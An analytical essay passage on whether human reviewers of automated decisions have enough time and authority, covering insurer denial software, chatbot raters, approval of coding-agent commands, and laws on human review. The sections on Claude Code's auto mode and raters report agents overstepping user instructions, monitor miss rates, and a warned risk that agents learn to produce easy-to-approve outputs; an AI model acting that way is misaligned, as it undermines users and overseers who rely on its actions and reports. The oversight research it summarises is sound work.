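However, a forecast can affect a decision even when a person makes it, because the forecast helps determine when a coordinator asks whether the patient still needs care. A coordinator with a 1% target then has a reason to refer the case instead of approving another week. The medical director can correct a premature referral, but how well this safeguard works depends on how often directors grant the extra days and how long they spend on each case. Neither figure appears to be public.

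UnitedHealth Group objected to releasing the measures it uses to judge coordinators, arguing that they were irrelevant because coordinators can't deny coverage. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026) rejected that argument in March and required the company to hand over records on how it had evaluated, paid and disciplined coordinators since November 2017. Those records should show how the target worked and what happened to coordinators who missed it.

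### The Senate report and the Lokken case

In October 2024 the majority staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations published *Refusal of Recovery*, a report on how Medicare Advantage insurers deny care after a hospital stay. The Minnesota court cites the report's finding that UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for this care more than doubled after the insurer began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019.

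The software may not have caused all of that increase, because naviHealth also brought its own staff and procedures. The additional denials weren't necessarily wrong either, since UnitedHealthcare might previously have approved too many stays. But a doubling is large enough to need an explanation. UnitedHealth Group points out that the report also discusses other tools, including a proposed one to flag cases likely to be appealed.

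The families of two patients who had died filed the lawsuit over nH Predict, Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group, in November 2023, and more plaintiffs have since joined. A spokesperson told Healthcare Dive that the case "has no merit". In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides the state laws they relied on. He let the plaintiffs continue to argue that UnitedHealthcare broke its contracts, which said that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make coverage decisions.

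The court may therefore rule on who made the decisions without ruling on how many were wrong. The same is largely true of the Cigna case now that Drozd has dismissed the claim for unpaid benefits.

In *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, Magistrate Judge Elkins (2026) gave the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to seek permission to represent other patients, and said the case should be ready for trial around 6 December 2027. Those dates may have changed, because on 1 September she extended a deadline for the plaintiffs' experts and asked both sides to propose changes to the other deadlines, according to a docket entry from the US District Court for the District of Minnesota (2026). She also let UnitedHealth Group add the defence it had requested in *Defendants' Motion to Amend* (2026), the filed rate doctrine, which limits lawsuits that would in effect change prices filed with a regulator.

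### What reversed appeals can show

In September 2026, social media posts claimed that UnitedHealth was using an AI with a 90% error rate. Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New*, traced the claim to the 2023 lawsuit. The plaintiffs had alleged that patients won more than 90% of their appeals against denials based on nH Predict. Even if correct, that figure covers only the denials that patients appealed.

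Cigna estimated that only 5% of people would challenge a PxDx denial. In a later article on Cigna, ProPublica reported a reversal rate of about 80% for denials of prior authorisation, an insurer's approval before treatment. Representative Cathy McMorris Rodgers wrote to Cigna that if these figures were any guide to PxDx, patients were paying for care their insurance should have covered.

Even if both figures applied to PxDx, they would say little about its overall error rate. Of 300,000 denials, patients would appeal 15,000 and win 12,000. If every appeal reached the right answer, at least 12,000 denials were wrong and at least 3,000 were right. Nobody would have tested the other 285,000. Two very different systems could produce the same appeal figures, as this invented example shows:

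| Out of 10,000 denials | Patients can usually tell when a denial is wrong | Patients appeal at random |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong denials | 1,000 | 8,000 |
| Appeals against wrong denials | 400 | 400 |
| Appeals against correct denials | 100 | 100 |
| Share of appeals that succeed | 80% | 80% |

Patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, especially if a doctor or lawyer helps them, so the reversal rate will often be higher than the error rate. But some people with strong cases don't appeal. A patient recovering from a stroke may be too ill, and someone with a $350 bill may decide that paying is easier. Ron Howrigon, a former Cigna executive, told ProPublica that insurers know when patients will "grumble but still write a check".

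As in content moderation, a reversal doesn't always mean that the original decision was wrong. Cigna says its medical directors will reverse a denial if an appeal brings new information showing that the care was necessary. An insurer that initially asked for too little information still shares the blame for such a denial. Insurers may also settle for practical reasons. KFF Health News' *Feds Rein In Use of Predictive Software That Limits Care* describes a patient who lost two appeals before his insurer agreed to pay, just before the hearing on his third. Counting only his first two appeals would have suggested that the denial was correct.

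A blind review of a random sample, like the test suggested for Meta's moderation, would give a much better estimate of the error rate. UnitedHealth Group says it has offered the Lokken plaintiffs the records of a random sample of patients, partly to help them identify the staff involved. Doctors could use the same kind of sample to estimate how many denials were wrong, including denials that patients never appealed.

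## People who rate chatbots and approve AI agents' actions

AI companies pay people to score chatbots' answers, often with a time limit for each task. Developers and office workers who check the work of AI agents seldom have a formal time limit, but an agent can produce work much faster than they can read it.

### How a score changes a chatbot

A rater typically sees a question and one or more answers from a chatbot, and either scores the answers or picks the best one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers use many such choices to train a second program, the reward model, to predict which answer raters would prefer. They then adjust the chatbot so that its answers get higher scores from the reward model. A common version uses this formula:

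chance that a rater prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + exp(−(score of A − score of B)))

If raters choose answers A and B equally often, the two get equal scores. The more often raters choose A, the further its score rises above B's. The formula doesn't include whether A is true, so the truth affects the scores only if it affects the raters' choices.

Developers can also use ratings only to test a model. Futurism's *AI Grunt Work* quotes Google as saying, in reply to a Guardian report of September 2025, that its raters' work helps measure how well its systems perform but that the ratings "do not directly impact our algorithms or models". Even in testing, bad ratings could make the worse of two versions look better.

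Google may use as many as 12,000 AI workers from seven to ten contractors, according to an estimate in The Nation (2025) by someone who works with the raters. AI companies increasingly want specialists. Dawn's *Behind generative AI curtain is gruelling, low-paid human work* (2025) reports that the company Outlier offers experts in subjects such as biology $30 to $50 an hour. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) reports that the people who now train AI include underemployed writers, professionals facing layoffs and recent graduates with advanced degrees.

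### Time limits and unclear targets

AWU-CWA, a union for workers at Google's parent company, and the advocacy group TechEquity published *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* in 2025. The report draws on a survey of 160 American data workers and interviews with 15 of them. The two groups recruited people through social media and worker networks, so workers with complaints were probably more likely to take part.

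Of those surveyed, 69% had to meet an average estimated time for each task. More than half of this group said the time was often too short to do the task accurately. A third of respondents skipped tasks or passed them on every week because of the time limits.

Some workers said they weren't paid for any extra time. One, who worked for the contractor Telus, had five minutes to check whether a YouTube video broke the rules, even if the video was three hours long. If the check took ten minutes, the worker was paid for five. Telus paid roughly $14 an hour, so the worker would earn only about $7 an hour for that task.

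On some Outlier projects, workers earned nothing for a task if they didn't submit it within the time limit. A rater who was still unsure 55 minutes into a one-hour task therefore had a strong reason to submit an answer anyway.

Only 14% of respondents said the standards for staying in good standing were completely clear. A content moderator with a 95% accuracy target can at least work out how many errors are allowed. One contractor on Google projects said they worried about whether colleagues were faster, because nobody explained how fast they had to be. Another recalled a manager telling raters to get their times down or lose their jobs, because the contracting company had not yet secured the project.

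The survey covers workers' opinions of their time limits but doesn't measure how many ratings were wrong. Other reporting supports their account of the pressure. Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’* cites a Bloomberg investigation that found people rating Bard, Google's earlier chatbot, sometimes had as little as three minutes per answer. OSNews' *Google’s AI chatbot is trained by humans who say they’re overworked* quotes Bloomberg's finding that raters without specific expertise assessed answers about medication doses and state laws.

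A rater employed by GlobalLogic told the Guardian that she felt pressure to work faster while she handled answers about chemotherapy for bladder cancer, Futurism reports. GlobalLogic had declined to comment when The Nation wrote about its raters a few months earlier. Scale AI, which owns Outlier, told the news agency AFP that workers can stop a task whenever they choose, according to Dawn. It was responding to complaints about disturbing material, not time limits.

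### What an hourly count leaves out

*Making Data Work Count* (Chandhiramowuli, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) describes how hourly targets affect annotators, who label data for AI systems and check the systems' output. The researchers spent 160 hours at two offices in India in 2022. One team leader told annotators to finish at least 25 tasks an hour, or 2.4 minutes each, before they could go to lunch.

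The company and its client negotiated these targets. Annotators tried a new kind of task for about an hour, and their manager proposed their average pace as the target. On one mapping project, the trial suggested 50 tasks an hour but the client wanted 60 to 70, which would cut the time per task from 72 seconds to 51 to 60 seconds. A short trial can't show how tired people will be after weeks of the same task. Managers could not easily object, because they were asking the same clients for more work.

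A quality checker reviewed the annotators' decisions, and any decision the checker changed counted as the annotator's error. Managers graded each annotator from 1 to 4 based on speed, accuracy and a "goodwill" score, which reflected factors such as how often the annotator asked for time off.

Fear of errors affected which tasks people did. One annotator had to decide whether two products matched, but couldn't tell if one of them was a film or a video game. Her colleagues weren't sure either, and one advised her to skip the task, since managers would lecture them if their accuracy fell.

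Skipping may have been the honest choice, because a guess could have put a wrong label in the data. But if everyone skips ambiguous items, the client's software gets few examples of them. If 5% of items are ambiguous and annotators skip four-fifths of those, only about 1% of the finished data will be ambiguous. The accuracy score will look excellent because annotators avoided the items they were likely to get wrong.

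The count also left out teamwork. One team checked bills for shops without tills, where cameras and software track what customers take. When an adult came in with three children who kept grabbing products, three or four annotators worked on the bill together, each following one child on video. The system credited each task to one person, so helping a colleague could lower an annotator's own count.

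Hourly counts had some legitimate uses. A sudden drop could mean that a tool had broken or an annotator needed help. One team leader worried when someone had matched only 30 or 40 of the day's target of 250 products by midday, because they would probably rush and make mistakes in the afternoon. Chandhiramowuli and colleagues did not measure whether this happened, or how error rates changed with the targets.

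### A medical answer that a rater can't check

Suppose a patient with bladder cancer and weak kidneys asks a chatbot about cisplatin, a common chemotherapy drug. Answer A correctly warns that cisplatin can damage the kidneys and that the doctor may need to choose a different drug. Answer B is longer, friendlier and better organised, but says weak kidneys make no difference.

A rater with no medical training has five minutes. Reading both answers and filling in the form takes three, which leaves two for checking. Each answer makes several claims, and the rater doesn't know which to doubt, so finding the error would take ten minutes on average. Raters who don't find it choose the more polished answer, B, 70% of the time. With these invented figures, the exponential formula from search theory gives the following results:

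| Time left for checking | Chance of finding the error | Raters who prefer the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 18% | 43% |
| 5 minutes | 39% | 58% |
| 12 minutes | 70% | 79% |

With two minutes to check, most raters prefer the wrong answer, so the reward model learns to score it higher. Collecting more ratings wouldn't help, because the raters share a weakness for polished answers. Training then pushes the chatbot towards answers like B. It may learn that a confident tone and a tidy layout earn high scores, and use them on questions unrelated to cancer.

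The right time limit also depends on the rater. A cancer specialist who needed one minute on average to find the error would find it within the same two minutes 86% of the time.

Google used to encourage raters to pass an answer to someone else if they lacked the expertise to rate it. In late 2024 it began encouraging them to rate the parts they understood, according to AWU-CWA and TechEquity. In this example, the rater would probably understand the tone and layout but not the medical claim, so would favour B. The rule would be less risky if raters also recorded what they couldn't judge, so developers could leave it out of the score or send it to a specialist.

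Some raters have used AI to do the work. *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work* (International Business Times, September 2026) reported that contractors on ChatGPT projects had lost their places for using AI to complete evaluations, which the project's rules banned. *OpenAI Has Quality Raters, AI Trainers* (Schwartz, 2026) compares these workers to the thousands of people who rate Google's search and AI results. An AI might well rate the cisplatin answers better than a hurried rater would. But developers would mistake its rating for an independent human judgement, and the AI might share the chatbot's errors.

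### Ninety-seven approvals in a hundred

Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, can ask its user for permission before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these requests, and its later article *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97%. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips these requests.

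An approval rate of 97% doesn't prove that users are approving commands without checking them, because a careful user would also approve every safe command. Anthropic acknowledges that most requests are probably for safe, routine commands.

It also reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code shows them before starting work. This suggests that they pay more attention to plans, but they might also reject a good plan because they prefer another approach. They would seldom have such a preference about a command that lists the files in a folder.

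An experiment by Anthropic gives much better evidence. It hired 1,053 testers through a research company to work with Claude Code in a test environment. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no damage. The testers caught 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%.

Someone who approved 97% of commands at random would catch 3% of the dangerous ones. The testers did better than that, so at least some of them were reading the commands. But their catch rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests, close to the 3% expected from random approval.

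Fatigue may not explain the whole decline, because the testers who got through 50 requests may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start. The testers also had no code of their own to lose, which could have made them less careful than ordinary users, but they knew they were being evaluated, which could have made them more careful. Anthropic ran the study to support a change to its own product, but even twice the measured catch rate would be worrying.

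### When the code passes its tests

A developer also has to decide whether an agent's finished code is any good. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 regular AI users and then ran an experiment with 36 people who could program in Python. The interviewees said they checked less when they were in a hurry, when little was at stake, or when the AI had been doing well. Some didn't notice they had stopped checking until something went wrong.

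In the experiment, each person completed six short programming tasks with an AI agent. The agent's first attempt was correct in two tasks. In two others it contained an error that the supplied tests revealed, and in the remaining two it contained one that they missed. The researchers had warned participants that the tests covered only basic functions. Participants could run their own tests, read the code or question the agent. They moved on once the code passed and they were satisfied.

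They fixed only 28 (39%) of the 71 hidden errors for which there were results. In 34 of the 43 cases where they failed, they rated their confidence in the code at four or five out of five.

The participants were not simply accepting the code:

| What participants did | Hidden errors, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Made some check beyond the supplied tests | 65 |
| Checked a risk relevant to the task | 40 |
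| Produced evidence of the error | 35 |
| Recognised the error | 30 |
| Fixed the error after these steps | 26 |

They fixed two more errors in other ways. The biggest drop came when participants had to decide what to check. In one task, the agent had to add up a customer's charges, but its code ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example wouldn't reveal the mistake, but testing a charge followed by an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero.

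Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the hidden error and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the difference may be time spent fixing the error, so it doesn't prove that more time would have helped participants catch the errors they missed. But a quota based on the faster tasks would leave people little time to fix any errors they found.

Participants fixed 28% of the hidden errors in the first three tasks and 51% in the last three. Between the two sets of tasks, the researchers showed them how their code had performed. Participants were no more likely to make extra checks afterwards, but their checks were better targeted. Seeing their own mistakes may have helped, although practice could also explain the improvement.

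Seeing an obvious failure may also make people more careful, but perhaps not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden errors when the previous task had a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when they did a task with correct code in between. Dissanayake and colleagues call this suggestive, because the second figure comes from only six people.

Employers who reward reviewers for constant activity could easily mistake careful work for idleness. When participants fixed a hidden error, they had spent 62% of the task not typing, compared with 43% when they missed it. They may have been reading or thinking during that time.

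The experiment doesn't show how often developers miss errors at work. Four of the six tasks began with faulty code, and people usually miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. Some participants also said they would have checked more carefully if the code had mattered. Comparable data are hard to find on how long developers spend reviewing agents' code in their jobs and how closely they read it.

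### Reports that take minutes to write

Office workers have a similar problem with documents. *‘Like drinking from a firehose’*, a comment piece by Tate and Yang, two researchers at Victoria University of Wellington, draws on an industry panel they held for business students. They write that someone with an AI tool can produce a plausible 50-page report in 15 to 30 minutes, even on an unfamiliar subject, and that an expert then needs hours to check and rewrite it.

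Tate and Yang roughly estimate that the writer of an advanced draft used to do about 80% of the work and the reviewer 20%, whereas now the writer does less than 20% and the reviewer more than 80%. At these ratios, one reviewer could once keep up with four writers, but each writer now needs at least four reviewers. If the organisation keeps the same staff, either reports pile up or reviewers spend less time on each. Tate and Yang say that reviewers sometimes have to "let it go".

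Managers may make the shortage worse by cutting staff. A senior manager at a multinational company told the panel that the company aimed to cut its engineering team to a quarter of its size within 18 months. Tate and Yang also describe expert reviewers burning out and leaving. If their replacements are junior staff who trust the AI more readily, the queue may shrink because the checks have become worse.

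A panel discussion can't establish how common these problems are, and the 80% and 20% figures aren't measurements. But whatever the exact numbers, AI has reduced the time needed to write a report by far more than the time needed to check one.

### Automatic checks and fewer human decisions

In August 2026, Anthropic began making "auto mode" the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans. In this mode, Claude Code lets routine actions through and sends riskier ones to a separate AI classifier that can block them, instead of asking the user about each action.

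The classifier gets the user's instructions and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations, which might make a bad action seem reasonable. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent usually looks for a safer way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the user has to approve actions again.

The argument for this design is that people are bad at checking a long stream of mostly safe actions. When Anthropic ran auto mode on the same 1,053 dangerous commands it had shown the testers, auto mode blocked 937 (89%). The testers had caught only six of the 116 it missed, so adding their checks would have raised the total from 937 to 943.

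People could do more good by concentrating on fewer decisions. Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 actions, ten of them dangerous, and its user has 13 minutes to check them. Reviewing every action would leave less than a second for each. Suppose instead that an automatic check flags 89% of the dangerous actions and 0.4% of the safe ones, the false-alarm rate in Anthropic's earlier test on its employees' real commands. It would flag about 13 actions, about nine of them dangerous, and the user could spend a minute on each. About one dangerous action would still go through unreviewed.

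Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose their mode and may have used auto mode for safer tasks. Also, an AI model judged how serious the harm was.

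One objection is that the automatic classifier isn't good enough to replace a careful person. In an earlier test on 52 real cases in which Claude Code had overstepped its instructions, the classifier missed 17%. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks an agent to tidy up a proposed code change hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the change's history. If the user read the agent's request for approval, they would know what they had meant.

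Anthropic says that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for people who carefully review every action. It still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to live systems. But users may think they review carefully when they don't. Participants in the Python experiment were usually confident about the code they had failed to fix.

Another objection is that people who rarely intervene may lose the ability to do it well. Mitchell and colleagues argue that using automation gradually erodes the skills and awareness that its overseers need. They accept that automatic checks and limits on an agent's authority can help, but want organisations to keep people in practice by having them regularly do the work without AI. They also recommend showing reviewers a complete piece of work instead of separate steps, so that reviewers can judge related actions together.

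Mitchell and colleagues also suggest planting known errors in an agent's output and giving reviewers who miss them a break, different work or more training. They acknowledge that employers could use this monitoring to punish people. A reviewer who fears punishment might reject anything unusual, which would catch more planted errors but also block good work. They did not test these remedies in their position paper.

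Users may instead adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that judging a search result is much easier than keeping track of an agent's plan while it acts. The testers' catch rate fell within a session, which somewhat supports their pessimism but doesn't show what people would learn over months.

Poor approvals could also affect future agents if developers treat approval as a sign of success and use it in training. A tired user's click would then have the same effect as a hurried rater's score. Mitchell and colleagues warn that agents could start producing confident summaries and simple plans that are easy to approve without much thought. They present this as a risk, not an observed result.

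Automatic checks on an agent's actions can also create more work for the people who review its code. Anthropic reports that users on team and enterprise plans who adopted auto mode submit about 25% more pull requests, sets of code changes that colleagues normally review before accepting. If those colleagues spend the same total time on reviews, they have about 20% less time for each pull request.

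## Laws that require human review to be meaningful

The American cap on cervical smears is unusual because it sets a numerical limit on a reviewer's workload. More general laws cover software that helps decide whether someone keeps their job or gets a loan, and they require a person to take part in the decision or review it afterwards. Some require little more than that person's presence. Others also address whether the reviewer has enough time to judge the case, the authority to change the outcome, and the freedom to disagree with the software.

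### Europe's limit on automated decisions

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has applied since May 2018. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. A company may still automate such a decision if a contract makes it necessary, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

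The word "solely" creates the loophole that Wagner described, because a company could try to escape the rule by adding someone who approves everything. European data protection regulators tried to close it in guidance they revised in 2018. They wrote that a company cannot avoid Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement". Under the guidance, the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

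The guidance sets no minimum time, but a reviewer can't consider all the relevant data in a second or two. Doctors who signed denials without seeing patients' records, as former Cigna employees described, would also fail the guidance's test, however much time they took.

### When the score is the decision

A German court asked the EU's Court of Justice how EU law applies when one company produces a score and another acts on it. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had given a bank a low score for a loan applicant, and the bank refused the loan. The applicant asked how SCHUFA had calculated the score. SCHUFA explained its method in general terms but kept the details secret, and said the bank had made the decision.

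On 7 December 2023 the Court of Justice ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court, banks refused a loan in almost all cases when the score was too low. The Court of Justice was also worried that counting only the bank's refusal as the decision would leave a gap in protection, because the applicant would have to ask the bank for an explanation when only SCHUFA knew how the score worked.

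Under the ruling, a bank employee's signature isn't enough to show that a person made the decision. The ruling doesn't define "strongly", though, and a high rate of agreement with the score doesn't by itself show how strongly the lender relies on it, since a careful lender will usually agree with an accurate score. A better test would compare applicants just above and just below the lender's cut-off, who should be nearly alike in other respects. If 90% of those just above it got loans and only 5% of those just below it did (invented figures), the score would be determining the outcome, regardless of the employee's review.

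### Uber's human reviewers

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered a case about Uber, which had human reviewers. Uber had closed drivers' accounts after its software flagged possible fraud. It said that its staff investigated these cases and that two members of a specialist team had to agree before it closed an account permanently. A lower court had accepted this explanation in 2021.

On 4 April 2023 the appeal court rejected it because Uber had not shown that its employees' involvement was much more than a symbolic act. Among other things, Uber had not properly explained the employees' qualifications and knowledge, or shown that anyone had discussed the accusations with the drivers in person. Two signatures were therefore not enough, and Uber had to prove that there was a real review behind them.

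A later case was simpler because the regulator found that no human had reviewed the decisions. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000. According to CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), the case began with a complaint on behalf of more than 170 drivers in France. Uber had suspended accounts over suspected fraud, and suspended or permanently closed others over low customer ratings, with a "complete absence of human intervention". The conduct lasted from 2018 to 2022, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026).

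*Meaningful Human Involvement Is Not A Rubber Stamp* (Hennis, 2026) reports that Uber is appealing and says people now take part in these decisions. The fine gives companies a strong reason to employ a reviewer, but it doesn't establish how much the reviewer has to do. Hennis, who writes for a compliance consultancy, suggests checking whether reviewers have the time, training and standing to voice disagreement that a manager would rather not hear. This is sensible advice, but Article 22 doesn't spell it out.

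### Article 14 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, regulates the design of AI systems as well as their use. Article 14 requires developers of "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to build them so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system.

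Article 14 also mentions automation bias by name and requires developers to enable overseers to "remain aware" of this tendency to rely too much on the system's output. Awareness may not be enough, since participants in the Python experiment left most of the hidden errors in place even though the researchers had warned them about the tests.

For some systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, two trained people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border uses. If each reviewer independently caught 60% of false matches, only 16% would get past both. In practice the share would probably be higher, because two strangers who look very alike can fool both reviewers.

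These rules were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them. In an opinion piece, *Under the EU AI Act, the human in the loop*, McClune (2026) writes that most global companies now have until December 2027, and complains that nobody says exactly who the overseer is or how to enforce the requirement. This is a little harsh, because Article 26 requires organisations to choose people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need. A court could decide that support includes enough time, but the Act doesn't specify how much, and it doesn't protect an overseer who misses a volume quota because they keep overriding the system.

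### Protection for reviewers of platform work

The EU's Platform Work Directive of 2024 addresses what happens to reviewers who disagree with an automated decision. It covers companies that use software to organise work such as taxi rides, deliveries and online tasks. EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law.

Only a human may decide to restrict, suspend or close a worker's account. The platform must give the worker written reasons, a contact person with the authority to discuss the decision, and, if the worker asks for a review, a reply within two weeks. It must also employ enough people to oversee its automated decisions effectively. Those people must have the authority to override the software, and the platform may not dismiss or discipline them for doing this job.

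That last rule directly addresses the main problem at naviHealth, where a target reportedly discouraged staff from departing from a forecast. A platform that fired an overseer for reversing too many suspensions would probably break the rule. It would be harder to prove that a platform had denied an overseer a promotion or given them worse shifts for the same reason.

The requirement to employ enough people comes close to regulating the time per item. If a platform gives one person 500 suspensions to review in an eight-hour shift, they have less than a minute for each, and a regulator could reasonably ask whether the platform employs enough people. But the directive protects only people who work through platforms in the EU, so it would not help an Amazon warehouse worker or a content moderator in India.

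### California and the meaning of "primarily"

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's *SB 947*, the No Robo Bosses Act, on 30 September 2026. From 1 July 2027, employers in the state may not discipline or dismiss a worker solely because of an automated system's output. An employer that "primarily relies" on the output must have a human reviewer corroborate it first.

CDF Labor Law (2026) explains that the reviewer can use the data behind the output or other relevant information, such as managers' evaluations, personnel files, the employee's work, peer reviews and witness interviews. If the reviewer cannot corroborate the output, or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it.

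The reviewer can therefore stop a bad decision, but letting the reviewer use the same data is a weakness. Suppose a scanner log shows that a warehouse worker was idle for 48 minutes. A reviewer can confirm the figure from the log without learning that a conveyor belt had broken. An earlier, stricter version of the bill required the reviewer to carry out an "independent investigation", according to an analysis for the California Legislature. An investigator would be more likely to ask the worker what had happened, although even that version didn't require interviews.

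The corroboration requirement applies only when an employer relies "primarily" on a system. If an employer said that a score was only one of several reasons for a dismissal, nobody would have to corroborate it. The worker may find this hard to dispute, because the employer has the records and doesn't have to tell anyone in advance that it uses the system. When an employer does rely primarily on a system, it must tell the worker afterwards and name someone to contact. The worker can then ask for a description of the data it used. Newsom vetoed a bill in 2025 that would have given workers notice beforehand, according to SmarterArticles.

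The penalty is up to $500 per violation. Workers can't sue under the act, so enforcement depends on the state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors. If a proper review took two hours of a manager's time at $60 an hour, it would cost $120. An employer who considered only the penalty would save money by skipping reviews unless at least 24% of violations led to a fine. Amazon's Baltimore warehouse dismissed 300 workers in about a year. An employer who broke the rule in that many dismissals would owe at most $150,000 if each counted as one violation.

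Employers also have other reasons to comply, including their reputation and the risk that a careless dismissal leads to a lawsuit under another law. Small penalties can also add up, as they did in Amazon's $5.9 million citation for warehouse quotas. But that citation covered tens of thousands of violations, and far fewer workers lose their jobs than work under a quota.

### Colorado's presumption

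Colorado has made it harder for employers to claim that an automated score had little effect on a hiring decision. On 19 November 2026, its attorney general adopted rules for a new law on automated decisions in areas such as employment, housing, lending, insurance and healthcare. Under the hiring rules quoted in Staney (2026), *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*, a system's rank, score, classification or recommendation for a candidate is presumed to have materially influenced the result if the employer looks at it before or during the decision.

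An employer can rebut this by showing that the person who decided independently reviewed substantial information besides the system's output and had "the time reasonably necessary" to do so. That person must have had the authority to carry out their own review and enough knowledge of the subject. The employer can also point to decisions that went against the system's output.

The rules give the example of a manager who reads work samples and interviews every candidate but also sees their AI scores. The presumption applies, but the manager can probably rebut it with evidence of the review. A manager who simply hires the top name on a ranked list cannot rebut it.

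An employer with more applicants would have more difficulty. Suppose software ranks 200 people and a recruiter has two hours to choose ten for interview. A recruiter who read every application would have 36 seconds for each. The recruiter might instead spend ten minutes on each of the top 12 and never open the other 188. The employer could show that someone had properly considered those 12, but most of the people with a reason to complain would be among the 188.

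Staney, who works in recruitment, points out that employers bought these tools to get through candidates faster, and that Colorado now treats that speed as evidence. The records that software keeps to enforce a quota could therefore help show that a review was too quick.

Overrides of the AI's output are weaker evidence, because a recruiter can soon produce plenty of them by picking a few candidates at random. Hennis makes a similar mistake in suggesting that reviewers should reach a different outcome often enough to prove that they can. Results from seeded test items would be much harder to fake.

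The presumption determines whether the law covers a decision, and doesn't establish that the employer did anything wrong. If the law does apply, a rejected candidate gets an explanation within 30 days and can ask for a human review. The employer has 45 days to finish the review and is not allowed to use AI to help with it. This second review could be more careful because only some candidates will ask for one. If 5% of 1,000 rejected candidates did, the employer could spend an hour on each of the 50 cases in less total time than it would take to spend four minutes on all 1,000.

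An employer that thinks it can rebut the presumption may decide it doesn't have to send the explanation. If the employer is wrong, the candidate may never find out there was a score to challenge. Staney notes that only the attorney general can enforce the law and that employers get 60 days to correct a violation.

Business groups think the rules go too far. *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), written for the US Chamber of Commerce before the final version, asked Colorado to narrow the presumption to match the statute. The statute applies only if the output affects the outcome and is more than a trivial factor, as *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) explains. A recruiter can see a score without using it, so the presumption will sometimes be wrong. The argument for it is that the employer can find out what the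 recruiter read, which a rejected candidate usually can't do.

Crenshaw also asked for at least 12 months to comply and complained that the state had not estimated the cost. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but Staney reports that the rules are not yet final and that a court order has paused enforcement. The order lasts until two weeks after a judge rules on a challenge by the AI company xAI.

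California has separate privacy rules that take effect on the same day and are more lenient about human involvement. They cover a system only if it substantially replaces human decision-making. Zweifel-Keegan explains that a company avoids coverage if its reviewer knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with any other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. Time is not a separate condition, though a reviewer with only a few seconds would struggle to do that analysis.

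| Law | Reviewer's time | Authority to change the outcome | Pressure to agree with the software |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22, with regulators' guidance | No minimum | Required | Not addressed |
| AI Act | "Necessary" support | Required | Overseers must be able to stay aware of automation bias |
| Platform Work Directive | Enough staff for effective oversight | Required | No dismissal or discipline for doing the job |
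| SB 947 | No minimum in published summaries | Employer can't use an output the reviewer rejects | Not addressed in published summaries |
| Colorado's rules | "Reasonably necessary" time, to rebut the presumption | Required, to rebut the presumption | Past disagreement counts as evidence |

None of these laws sets a numerical limit like the 100-slide cap. A single limit would be hard to choose because the same law may cover a two-page job application and a long fraud investigation. A flexible standard can suit both, but a reviewer whose manager sets an unreasonable quota can't easily point to the rule it breaks. Some reviewers also fall outside these laws. Colorado's law, for instance, doesn't cover content moderation decisions.

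### Green's case against relying on oversight

Green argues that laws like these give false assurance, because the promise of human review can help a bad system get adopted. He surveys oversight policies and divides them into three kinds. The first restricts decisions made solely by a machine, which leaves out the many systems that advise a person. The second requires that officials keep the discretion to disagree with the machine, but people often use this discretion badly. The third requires "meaningful" involvement, which usually means that reviewers must understand the system and be able to override it. Green found little evidence that meeting these conditions makes people good at catching errors.

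He proposes institutional oversight instead. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and give evidence that its planned form of human review works. The public could then examine that justification, and the agency would need democratic approval to go ahead.

For a benefit-fraud system, an agency could give reviewers 1,000 old cases with known answers, at the pace it planned to require, and compare their decisions with the software's. Michigan might have discovered this way, before it took anyone's wages, that most of MIDAS's fraud accusations were false.

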